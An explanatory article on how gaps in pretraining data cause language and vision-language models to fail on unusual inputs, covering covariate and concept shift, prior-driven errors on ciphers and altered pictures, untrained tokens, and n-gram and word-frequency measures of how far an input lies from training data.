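# Distribution shift in pretraining data as a cause of AI failures on unusual inputs

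## What a model was trained on, and what makes an input unusual

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model was trained on and the inputs it receives in use. For example, a model trained to find tumours in tissue slides from a few hospitals may do worse on slides from another hospital. The problem is old, but it has a newer version in models that take in text, images and sound, which may solve a task presented in one form and fail at the same task in another. A common explanation is that the form on which the model fails was rare or absent in the training data. This is sometimes right, but it is easy to offer without checking.

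In one problem from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school arithmetic problems, Marissa is hiking a 12-mile trail. She walks the first 4 miles in one hour and the next 2 miles in another. How fast must she walk the rest to average 4 miles per hour? At that average the whole trail takes 3 hours, so she has 1 hour left for the last 6 miles and must walk at 6 miles per hour. A pupil could type this problem into a chat window, upload a clean image of the typed text, or photograph a handwritten copy. These are matched versions, meaning forms of one problem with the same content and the same correct answer. Rendering means turning typed text into an image with a chosen font, colour, size and resolution.

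Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, the typed and rendered versions. The model worked through the steps and answered 6 when given the typed text, but wrote no steps and answered 12 when given the image.

### From training data to an answer

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. The model learns to predict a huge body of text and, in many newer systems, images or sound. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe this as an estimation problem. A training distribution p gives each possible document a probability, and the model approximates p from samples. The pretraining distribution is the mix of texts, images or sounds the model learns from, including how often each kind appears. Post-training is the later stages, which shape how the model responds.

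Few developers publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of training for one family of language models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A second stage of 100 billion tokens concentrated on mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a third on long documents. Post-training then used worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. The second stage already contained instructions and worked reasoning, so pretraining and post-training are less distinct than their names suggest.

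Language models read and write in tokens. A token can be a short word, part of a longer one, a few digits, or a punctuation mark. The model does not receive the letters one by one, which probably contributes to some odd failures. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word has only one.

Images need a further step before a language model can process them. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a common design with three parts. A vision encoder, a neural network with its own earlier training, turns regions of the picture into lists of numbers called features. A small network called the merger then compresses each two-by-two block of features into one visual token, in the same numerical format the language model uses for text. The language model processes the visual and text tokens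 together. Some designs omit the encoder, and *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) examines what they lose by doing so.

The three parts were trained differently. The Qwen developers started with an encoder already trained on images and a language model already trained on text. They first trained only the merger, on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained all three parts together on roughly 2 trillion more. The language model may therefore have had plenty of training on arithmetic like Marissa's problem, while the encoder may have had very little on the kind of handwriting the problem is written in.

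Many models write out intermediate steps, called written reasoning or chain of thought, before giving their answer. Whether they do so depends heavily on post-training. Ettinger and colleagues made one Olmo 3 model that writes long reasoning before it answers and another that responds directly, both from the same base model.

### Which inputs occur, and which answers are right

If x is an input and y is its answer, then p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) is the probability that a given answer is right for that input. Their product is the joint distribution of the data, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x). The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the broadest definition of distribution shift, which is any difference between the training and test distributions. The difference can come from a change in p(x) or in p(y|x).

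In covariate shift, p(x) changes to q(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons, where a cat is still labeled a cat. A handwritten version of Marissa's problem is also a covariate shift, because the answer is still 6.

In concept shift, by contrast, the inputs stay the same but the right answers change. A British reader takes "1,250 km" to mean over a thousand kilometres, while a German reader takes the comma as a decimal point and reads one and a quarter. A model that learned only the British convention will fail on German worksheets, and training it on new fonts will not help. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) also lists label shift, in which some answers become more or less common but the kinds of input that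 go with each answer stay the same. A rough example is an exam with far more fractional answers than the textbook had.

Most claims that a model failed because an input was unfamiliar are claims about covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for any given input is assumed to stay the same. That assumption is easy to check with matched versions of an input.

### Thin coverage and missing coverage

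A coverage gap is a kind of input that appears rarely in the training data (thin coverage) or not at all (missing coverage). Here, an unusual input is one from a coverage gap.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, makes the distinction precise. It treats all data as a mixture of domains, each with its own distribution P_d and a weight q_d. The training distribution is the sum of q_d P_d over all domains, and the test distribution is the same sum with different weights. Suppose the domains are typed text, clean renderings and handwriting. If handwriting has zero weight in training and a positive weight in use, coverage is missing. If handwriting makes up one in a thousand training examples but everything a school uploads, coverage is thin, and the weight has gone from 0.001 to 1. Koh and colleagues concede that the boundary blurs when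 a domain appears very rarely.

Missing coverage also limits what anyone can learn from the data. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined where training and test inputs do not overlap. If the training data contains no handwritten pages, it provides no p(y|x) for handwritten pages to compare with the one at test time. We know from arithmetic that Marissa's answer is still 6, and we could not have learned this from any statistic of the training set.

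Neither kind of gap has to cause errors. The appendix to the WILDS paper by Koh and colleagues describes real shifts that did not appreciably reduce accuracy, including new locations in object recognition for self-driving cars and new users in the rating of Yelp reviews. Koh and colleagues chose the datasets in the main collection because accuracy fell, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often shifts do harm. In one of those datasets, a model that classified land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Anyone who finds a coverage gap still has to show that it caused the failure.

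### Look, task and output

Handwriting changes how Marissa's problem looks. The task can also differ from the training data, as when a teacher asks the model to mark a pupil's solution instead of solving the problem. So can the kind of output requested, such as a bare number, a full derivation or an HTML table. A model that is familiar with each of these separately may still be unfamiliar with the combination.

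*FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) describes an open collection of image and text training data and lists the sizes of its 185 subsets. The handwriting subsets contain about 480,000 of the 17 million images, or just under 3%. Most of these subsets are transcription tasks. A model trained on this collection would have transcribed many handwritten formulas but solved very few handwritten word problems. If it then failed on Marissa's problem, knowing that its training data included handwriting would do little to explain the failure.

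The reverse also occurs. Olmo 3's pretraining data include many academic PDFs that a program had converted to plain text. An image model built on Olmo 3 would start out trained on the text of those papers but not on images of their pages.

### Unusual to people, rare in training

People judge an input by how hard they find it, which is a poor guide to how often it appears in training data. Most adults can easily read a neatly handwritten sum, and few would call a dense page of a technical PDF easy, but the dense pages are far more common in FineVision. Its three largest sets of document pages hold about 2.7 million images, nearly six times as many as all the handwriting. The difference is even larger when measured by the length of the answers the model has to learn, since those pages account for about a third of all answer tokens and handwriting for about 0.1%.

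FineVision is not the training data of a leading commercial model, but other developers also report training on many documents. The Qwen3-VL developers used 4 million internal documents and 3 million PDFs from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In the default mixture of *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, a single set of document pages supplies 21% of the tokens.

Results on real pages loosely fit this explanation. On QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, all five models that Sun and colleagues tested did better with images of the PDF pages than with plain text. GPT-5.2 rose from 51.92% to 77.25%. Sun and colleagues attribute the gains to the many documents in pretraining data, but they did not inspect that data. They also say they removed questions that depend on figures and tables, yet their appendix lists the same scores for exactly those questions. A page image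 holds more information than the text for such questions, which could also explain the gains.

Recent models whose developers describe their data were trained on at least some handwriting. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) lists it among the pretraining material for reading text in images. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) also lists it, for a small document-reading model trained on about 72 million sampled examples. Neither report gives the share of handwriting, so we don't know whether coverage is thin.

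Handwriting also covers several kinds of input, and a model's result on one is weak evidence of how it will do on the others. *Seeing the Big Picture* (2025) tested models on 288 handwritten arithmetic answers by middle school pupils in Ghana, and the best model graded them with 95% accuracy, close to human level. *WildHandBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 500 much harder documents, including medical records, old archives and calligraphy. People scored 77.09% on these, and the best of 18 models scored 71.85%. On running text, the best model made fewer errors than people did, partly because it kept more closely to the required format. Sun and colleagues used a decorative font as their "handwriting", which lacks the variation of writing done with a real pen.

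### Why the cause matters

A model's score on problems in an unfamiliar format can understate what it can do. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.56% of the GSM8K problems as typed text and 30.71% as clean images. Someone who saw only the image score could conclude that the model cannot do school arithmetic. GPT-5.2 scored 95.83% on the text and 96.51% on the images, so the images were usable.

The opposite mistake, expecting a score on mostly printed pages to hold for handwriting, is likely to do more harm in practice. The top model on OmniDocBench, where most pages are printed, scores 96.34%, and no model in the study by Zhang and colleagues came near that on handwriting. The two tests use different documents, so the gap is not due to handwriting alone. Still, a hospital that used the OmniDocBench score to choose a model for its handwritten records would expect far too much of it.

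The right repair also depends on the cause. More handwriting in the training data should help if the model fails because it saw too little of it, but may do nothing if the cause is the modality, meaning the channel (text, image or speech) that carries the content. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) defines the modality gap as the difference in accuracy between plain text and the same text shown as an image. This measurement doesn't identify the cause of the gap. A modality effect is narrower, because it is a change in performance caused by the channel itself, and it remains when the inputs in both channels are equally familiar. For one model in *VISTA-Bench*, large letters in standard fonts closed the gap almost entirely. Since the text was still presented as an image, the channel alone cannot have caused the gap seen with smaller or more unusual lettering.

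Telling such causes apart requires ablations, which are experiments that change or remove one factor and hold the rest fixed. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) gave models 10,000 multiplications, such as 47 × 36, as text, as images and, where possible, as speech. The models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in every modality, but most failed at the multiplication in every modality, including text, once the numbers grew long.

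Besides an unfamiliar look, the main possible causes of failure are a modality effect, detail lost between the picture and the language model, missing written reasoning, and a problem that is too hard in any form. Missing reasoning is the most visible of these in Marissa's trail, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not cleanly separate it from the others.

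## How gaps in training data turn into wrong answers

A gap in training data can lead to a wrong answer in at least four ways. The model may give a common answer where a rare one is correct. Its vocabulary may contain tokens that rarely appeared in its training data. It may lack the features needed to distinguish two unfamiliar inputs. Or it may have learned every part of a task but fail to combine them in a new way.

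### A common answer in place of the correct one

Rot-13 is a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. When GPT-4 decoded a rot-13 sentence asking whether some people are building "a bridge of their owl", it wrote "own" instead of "owl", even though "owl" is "bjy" in rot-13 and "own" is "bja".

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, explain such errors with Bayes' rule:

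P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

P(output) is the prior, or how likely a piece of text is before the model takes the cipher into account. P(input | output) is the likelihood, or how well the cipher text fits that output. The model should favour the output with the largest product of the two.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two words are possible. In this sentence "own" has a prior of 0.99 and "owl" a prior of 0.01. The model has a shaky grasp of the cipher, so it gives "bjy" a likelihood of 0.9 if the word is "owl" and 0.1 if the word is "own". The products are:

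- "owl": 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009
- "own": 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.108, gives "owl" a probability of 8.3% and "own" 91.7%. The cipher text favours "owl" by 9 to 1, but the prior favours "own" by 99 to 1, so the wrong word is more probable. Suppose the model decodes the cipher more reliably, and the likelihoods are 0.999 for "owl" and 0.001 for "own". The products become 0.00999 and 0.00099, and the probability of "owl" rises to 91%. "Owl" becomes the more probable word once the cipher text favours it by more than 99 to 1. A model that decoded the cipher perfectly would give "own" a likelihood of zero, and the prior would not matter.

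McCoy and colleagues argue that a system trained to predict text should behave roughly as if it performed this calculation, though they do not claim that a language model actually does so. A gap in the training data can then cause errors through either factor in the product. The model learns a rare task badly, which makes the evidence weak, and a rare answer has a low prior.

### Ciphers, acronyms and sorting

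McCoy and colleagues made three predictions from this argument. Language models should do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. They should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. They should sometimes do better when the input is likely, although this should matter less than the output. All of this should hold even where a fixed rule determines the answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which was then one of the strongest models, on eleven tasks. Some of GPT-4's accuracies were:

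| What varied | Task | Common or likely version | Rare or unlikely version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Form an acronym | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
| Task | Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |
| Task | Apply a formula | Celsius to Fahrenheit, 9/5 x + 32: 33% | 7/5 x + 31: 0% |
| Output | Decode rot-13 | Ordinary sentence: 51% | Jumbled words: 13% |
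| Output | Reverse a list of words | Ordinary sentence: 97% | Jumbled words: 53% |
| Input | Encode in rot-13 | Ordinary sentence: 21% | Jumbled words: 11% |
| Input | Give a public figure's birthday | Often mentioned online: 99% | Rarely mentioned: 23% |

The contrast was sharpest with shift ciphers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Counting back two letters is no harder than counting back three, so difficulty does not explain the gap. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common online, and they were the only ones on which GPT-4 scored above 3%.

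GPT-4 also made different kinds of errors as the cipher became less familiar. With a shift of 13, its answers were on average 3.4 single-letter changes away from the correct sentence. With a shift of 10, the average was 68.4, and some answers were famous lines unrelated to the input, including the start of Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech. The Bayes argument predicts such errors when the model gets almost no evidence from the input. The wording of the request can also raise a word's prior. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 turned "decision" into "decryption", which is rarer in general but likely in a conversation about ciphers.

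The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), also tested Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, and the results supported the same predictions. All of these models are far less capable than those of late 2026, so the accuracies are mainly of historical interest.

The evidence linking task frequency to accuracy is correlational. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so McCoy and colleagues counted how often each task occurs in C4 and the Pile, two public collections of internet text that are imperfect substitutes. A shift of 13 is by far the most common shift cipher in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. A rare task may also be harder for some other reason, which is plausible for sorting backwards.

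Some of the comparisons reduce that second worry. C4 mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well both ways (82% and 80%). When it had to count the words in a list, its accuracy correlated more strongly with how often the correct number appears in C4 (a rank correlation of 0.84) than with the length of the list (0.70). In one example, it counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 when there were 29. None of these tests changed the training data to see whether accuracy changed too, and none examined post-training.

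The comparisons between likely and unlikely answers are stronger evidence, because the cipher stays the same and only the sentence changes. McCoy and colleagues also took ordinary sentences and replaced one word with a similar but implausible one, as with "owl". Both models wrote the plausible word more often than the correct one, which is the error the Bayes argument predicts.

### Pictures of familiar things with one part changed

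The same kind of error occurs with images. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used image generators and scripts to add a leg to an animal, a stripe to the Adidas logo or a row to a chessboard. They asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the legs, stripes or rows. The models made no mistakes on unaltered pictures, but their accuracy averaged 17.05% on a set of altered pictures, optical illusions and patterned grids, and 2.12% on animals' legs. Across all the tests, 75.70% of the answers matched the familiar version or the surrounding pattern.

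A picture of a five-legged dog shows all five legs, but it also shows a dog, and models have a strong prior that dogs have four. Vo and colleagues tried to weaken this prior by removing the background. Accuracy rose to 38.14%, and the share of familiar answers fell to 35.12%. That share fell by about twice as much as accuracy rose, so almost half of the familiar answers that disappeared were replaced by other wrong answers. The strong prior was therefore not the only problem.

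Poor counting could explain part of the result. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with mostly small numbers and 554 matched pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones, while sixteen models fell from 91.6% to 49.5%. In 77% of their errors on the altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. Poor counting alone should have spread the errors over more numbers.

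When Alzahrani and colleagues removed a part, such as one of four legs, the models gave the usual number about two thirds of the time, but when they added parts, the models did so 22% to 36% of the time. Accuracy was lowest for insects and other bugs, at 20%, compared with 82% for buildings. This may be because the models have a stronger prior for insects, which nearly always have six legs, than for buildings, which vary more. But Alzahrani and colleagues did not measure how often each number occurs in any model's training data, so this link to frequency is also correlational.

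They also tested whether the wording of the question triggered the prior. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" changed almost nothing, so recognising the parrot in the picture seems to be enough to trigger it. Vo and colleagues found that printing the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas" above a four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points. The two results are compatible because a printed name can strengthen a prior that the picture has already triggered.

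Newer models still make these errors. In the *CounterCount* tests, with reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% on ordinary pictures and 47.5% on altered ones. The best model, the open Gemma-4-31B, reached 64.6% on the altered pictures. *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 50.8% for GPT-6 Luna, 62.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 74.7% for the open Qwen3.8-27B on 128 questions from the collection by Vo and colleagues. This question set is different and much smaller, so the rise from 17.05% does not measure progress. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026.

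A model can score low on altered pictures for reasons other than relying on a prior. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5's score fell from 78.3% on ordinary pictures to 46.7% on altered ones. But it also failed on more than a fifth of the ordinary pictures, where the familiar answer was correct. The questions also mentioned the usual case first, which probably strengthened the prior and made the drop larger than it would be with a neutral question.

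### Tokens that training hardly touched

A language model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens. Developers usually build this list before training, using a program that merges character sequences that occur often in a sample of text. If that sample differs from the training data, the list can include tokens that almost never appear in the training data.

The model stores an input vector for each token. This list of numbers usually starts out random, and training adjusts it when the token occurs in a training text. If a token never occurs, its vector gets no such adjustment and carries no useful information about what the token means or how to spell it. At each step, training also lowers the model's scores for tokens that did not come next. The score for a token that never comes next only goes down, so the model becomes very unlikely to produce it.

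The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user. In early 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that the name was a single token in the vocabulary of OpenAI's models. When they asked a model to repeat it, the model could answer with the unrelated word "distribute". This probably happened because the text used to build the vocabulary contained many posts by this user, but the text used to train the model contained few or none.

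This failure is fairly easy to diagnose. An edit that a person would hardly notice, such as changing a capital letter or inserting a hyphen, usually makes the program split the string into several ordinary tokens. If the model can then repeat the edited string, the rare token was the cause.

Most tokens for common words do not have this problem. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words, and both models got more than 99% right. Images also avoid this form of the problem. In designs like Qwen3-VL's, the encoder and merger compute each visual token from the picture, so no stored vector can be left untrained. The encoder can still produce poor features for an unfamiliar picture.

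### Inputs the model cannot tell apart

In much of continental Europe, people write a 1 with a long upstroke, which can look like a British 7. If a German pupil copies out Marissa's problem by hand, and the encoder was trained on very few examples of this style, it may give the 12 in "12-mile trail" almost the same features as a 72. When two pictures x₁ and x₂ produce identical features, so that f(x₁) = f(x₂), the language model receives the same input for both and can answer them differently only by chance. The likelihoods are then equal, so the answer depends on the prior. If 12-mile trails are more common than 72-mile trails, the model will usually be right, but by luck, and it will fail when the trail really is 72 miles long.

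The wrong answer may therefore look the same as one the model gives when it has good evidence but a stronger prior. To tell the two apart, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the picture from the model's internal features. The features contain the information if the probe succeeds, and may lack it if the probe fails. Vo and colleagues probed image encoders for the number of legs and reached 95.26% accuracy, so missing features probably don't explain most of the errors on legs. But probing requires access to a model's internals, so this result comes from open models, not the closed ones that scored 2.12%.

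Alzahrani and colleagues found more direct signs that models underuse evidence they already have. They measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly, it gave the parts being counted 35.2% more attention than when it answered wrongly. This is a correlation, so they also raised the attention to those parts in 14 open models. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points on average. The change added no information to the image, so some of the evidence must already have been there. But a gain of 3.3 points leaves most of the errors unexplained.

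Some errors on logos may have a different cause. In the study by Vo and colleagues, the models correctly counted the altered parts of logos 17.57% of the time on shoes but only 0.44% on cars, where the logos were often much smaller. The image encoder may have lost some of the detail before it reached the language model. That loss would not show a gap in the training data, because an encoder that has seen plenty of logos can still fail on a tiny one.

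A language model can lack the information that distinguishes one rare name from another. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the birthday of Jacques Hanegraaf, who was born on December 14, 1960. It answered November 16, 1960, which is plausible and has the right year. No general rule links a name to a birthday, so a model can answer correctly only if the date was in its training data or it can get the date from another source.

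### Known parts in a new combination

GPT-4 could spell and form acronyms from first letters, but it formed only 3% of acronyms from second letters correctly. It seems to have had the necessary skills but been unable to combine them reliably. The spelling test used one-token words and the acronym test used two-token words, so the results don't fully show that it had every skill it needed.

In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) asked GPT-4o to encode and decode ciphers, and to write out a table of which letter stands for which before giving the answer. The table was correct whenever its format was valid. On English text, 80% of the answers were correct when the cipher shifted letters by 3, but only 10% were correct with a shift of 6 and 2% with a shift of 9. The model produced the right table but then failed to apply it. Splitting tokens into letters may have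 been part of the difficulty, since cipher text breaks up into tokens in unusual ways.

The keyboard cipher, which replaces each letter with the one to its right on a keyboard, separates missing knowledge from failed recombination more clearly. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 a worked example and asked it to encode 100 sentences letter by letter. It encoded none of them correctly, and its typical answer was 18 single-letter changes away from the correct one. Adding the keyboard layout to the prompt reduced that number to 8. Listing the replacement for every letter reduced it to 4, and 12% of the sentences were then fully correct. Supplying the missing knowledge removed most of the individual errors, but GPT-4 still could not apply it reliably.

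A likely answer can hide this weakness. Musawi and Lu had GPT-4o decode both English text and nonsense words, this time without prescribing a method:

| Shift | English text | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 28% |
| 6 | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | 68% | 32% |

The decoding rule is the same for English and nonsense words. With English, the model can correct a badly decoded letter by guessing the word, or it may have memorised the enciphered form of a common word. Neither helps with nonsense words, and the familiar shift of 3 gave no advantage on them, although each figure is based on only 25 texts. Someone who tested GPT-4o only on English with a shift of 3 would have concluded that it could decode ciphers perfectly.

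People's names are also hard to guess from context. *CipherBank* (2025), another set of decryption problems, reports that models made many errors in names when decrypting two of its ciphers, including one that swaps pairs of letters.

A search of the training data can easily miss this kind of gap because every part may be present even though the combination is rare, as with handwritten word problems in FineVision. Researchers can test the effect of such gaps more directly by training models from scratch with chosen combinations left out.

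### What written reasoning repairs

Written reasoning should help most with recombination, because it breaks an unfamiliar task into familiar steps and lets the model use its own intermediate results. In tests by Musawi and Lu, GPT-4o decoded 11% of English texts correctly at a shift of 6 when it had to give only the answer, and 40% when the prompt didn't restrict its response. With the unrestricted prompt, it usually decoded the text letter by letter, and all of its correct answers at this shift came from those responses. Writing the table first without working through the letters was no better than answering directly.

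*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the *Embers* tests on a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. On second-letter acronyms, where GPT-4 had scored 3%, o1 scored 99.9%. Across five kinds of task, it did about equally well on common and rare versions. The tasks might have been too easy to show a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made them harder, and a difference appeared. When all the words in a list began with i, o1 sorted better in alphabetical than in reverse order. On unlikely sentences, it decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12.

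The probability of the answer still affected o1's accuracy a good deal. On ciphers, o1 scored 92% for the most likely sentences and 47% for the least likely. It also tended to write more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely, so some of the extra difficulty led to longer reasoning instead of errors. It is unclear from the comparison with GPT-4 how much of the improvement came from reasoning, because the two models probably differ in other ways.

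Alzahrani and colleagues ran a better test by switching reasoning on and off in the same model. Across four open models, reasoning raised accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points on average. A warning that some pictures might be altered raised it by 4.3 points across all 16 models. Reasoning may help so little because a model can begin by writing that the picture shows a dog and that dogs have four legs, which repeats what the model already expected and adds no evidence against it.

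Longer reasoning does not always improve accuracy either. Vo and colleagues found that accuracy first rose with the number of reasoning tokens, to about 40% on some questions, and then fell. This is a correlation, since the models set their own reasoning length and may have produced more tokens on harder pictures. Familiar answers became steadily less common as the reasoning grew longer, even where accuracy was falling, so longer reasoning may have replaced some familiar wrong answers with other wrong answers.

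The content of the reasoning steps seems to matter more than their number. In experiments by Zhang, Dong and colleagues, a general instruction to reason step by step moved Qwen3.8-27B's score on altered pictures from 74.7% to 75.3%, which is well within the variation between runs. Giving the model a finer view of the image and a specific procedure for counting raised its score to 87.0%. When they built these changes into the model's weights, the finer view alone brought the score to 78.4%, and adding the procedure brought it to 91.1%. Most of the gain came from changing how the model counted, which suggests that it could already see most of the altered parts.

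Reasoning can do little about an untrained token or missing features, because it can only work with what has reached the language model. It can help indirectly if the model uses a tool, for example to split a string into letters or enlarge part of a picture. In the tests by Vo and colleagues, o4-mini could crop and zoom but used its tools on only 29.66% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by 1.9 points. Sun, Tu and colleagues supplied the crops and enlarged views themselves, so the models didn't have to decide whether to make them. These helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but made little difference to several open models or lowered their accuracy. Reasoning also can't help when the model doesn't write any, as when Qwen3-VL-8B answered 12 to the image of Marissa's problem.

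## Measuring how far an input lies from the training data

Anyone who suspects that a gap in the training data caused a failure needs to measure how far the input lies from that data without relying on the model's answer. If an input counts as unusual because the model failed on it, distribution shift can explain every failure after the fact without helping to predict any. The simplest measures require only a search engine. Others require the model's token probabilities, its internal features or a sample of its training data.

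### Counting words and phrases

The simplest check is to search the training data for the input's wording. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search engine for 46 terabytes of text, covering two public training collections, the Pile and DCLM-baseline, and three Common Crawl snapshots of the web from early 2025. Anyone can use it through a web page to count the exact occurrences of any string within seconds.

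To score a longer text, Xu and colleagues cut it into overlapping pieces and calculate the share that occurs somewhere in the corpus:

η = (pieces found at least once) / (all pieces)

One study looked for test questions that had leaked onto the web by splitting each question into 50-character pieces, each starting one word after the last. It called a question "dirty" if η, the share of its pieces found in the corpus, was 80% or more, and "clean" if η was under 20%. A low η can also point to a coverage gap, because it means the question's wording is rare in the corpus. A very high η is a warning too, because the model may have memorised the question along with its answer.

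A small example shows the calculation with word n-grams, which are runs of n words. Suppose the whole corpus consists of four invented sentences:

- How fast must she walk to catch the bus?
- They walk the last mile in silence.
- She ran the last six miles alone.
- What speed did the coach demand of her?

Marissa's problem could end with "How fast must she walk the last six miles?" or with "The last six miles demand of her what speed?" Both questions have nine words and the same answer. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the common phrasing contains seven three-word phrases, and the corpus has all of them except "she walk the". Its η is 6/7, or 86%. The rare phrasing also contains seven, but the corpus has only "the last six", "last six miles" and "demand of her", so its η is 3/7, or 43%. The result depends on the length of the phrases:

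| Phrase length | Common phrasing | Rare phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| 3 words | 6 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| 5 words | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Single words do not distinguish the two phrasings, and five-word phrases make even the common one look new. The useful phrase length is greater in a real corpus, because almost any three ordinary words occur together somewhere in 46 terabytes.

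Counts also give probabilities. The chance that a word w comes next is roughly count(previous words followed by w) / count(previous words). In the small corpus, "the last" occurs twice and "six" follows it once, so the probability of "six" is 1/2. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared such estimates with the predictions of models of up to 12 billion parameters, using counts from each model's own training data. Word frequency, n-gram probability and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context together explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities for words. As training went on, the predictions depended less on single-word frequencies and more on longer phrases. Counts can therefore be a good guide to which words a model will predict. It is harder to predict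 whether a model will solve a problem, and the paper did not test this.

Exact matching can underestimate or overestimate how familiar an input is. Changing the length of Marissa's trail from 12 miles to 13 can turn a common string into one that never appears in the training data, even though the kind of problem is just as familiar. A phrase may also be common in the training data but appear only in contexts unrelated to the task.

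### Word frequencies and benchmark accuracy

Word counts can also compare a whole corpus with a whole benchmark. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, use a measure called unigram cross-entropy:

UCE(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w) = H(Q) + D(Q‖P)

Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's text that consists of the word w, P(w) is its share of the corpus, and the sum runs over the benchmark's words. Each use of a word in the benchmark contributes about 10 bits if the word makes up a thousandth of the corpus, and about 20 bits if it makes up a millionth. UCE is the average contribution per word. H(Q), the entropy of the benchmark's word frequencies, does not depend on the corpus, so any difference in UCE between corpora comes from D(Q‖P), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as the two sets of frequencies become more different.

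Kim and colleagues trained models from scratch with one recipe and varied the corpus. These are some results for models with 3.36 billion parameters, each trained on 60 billion tokens:

| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 11.19 bits, 73.7% | 11.55 bits, 70.2% | 11.65 bits, 60.8% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a scene) | 11.21 bits, 46.6% | 11.06 bits, 48.5% | 11.04 bits, 49.0% |
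| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 11.62 bits, 75.1% | 11.49 bits, 75.9% | 11.39 bits, 76.3% |
| SWAG (continuing a scene) | 11.41 bits, 49.4% | 11.10 bits, 52.8% | 11.24 bits, 50.9% |

On all ten benchmarks in this comparison, a corpus with a lower UCE gave a better score. General quality can't explain the pattern, because FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, came first on school science and last on the other three benchmarks in the table. Nearly every benchmark word occurred in every corpus, so the corpora differed mainly in how thinly they covered those words. The ranking on MMLU, a broad test with four options per question, means little, however, because all three models scored between 23.8% and 25.2%, about what guessing would give.

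The change in accuracy per bit varies between benchmarks. Between the best and worst corpus, a difference of 0.45 bits corresponded to 12.9 points of accuracy on ARC-Easy, while 0.23 bits corresponded to only 1.1 points on PIQA. UCE values also can't be compared across benchmarks, because H(Q) differs between them by up to 1.86 bits.

The corpora also differ in genre and in how their makers filtered them, so these comparisons show only a correlation. Kim and colleagues therefore changed the word frequencies within one corpus. They ranked the documents in DCLM by how well their words matched seven benchmarks, kept the top 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%, and trained models of 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens from each selection. Accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose with each smaller selection, by about 14 points per bit, but showed no trend on four other benchmarks. In FineWeb-Edu, the rise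 was about 8 points per bit. Leaked test questions explain little of the gain in DCLM. When they removed the documents that overlapped with the benchmarks and repeated the selection and training, 3.40 points of a 4.13-point gain remained.

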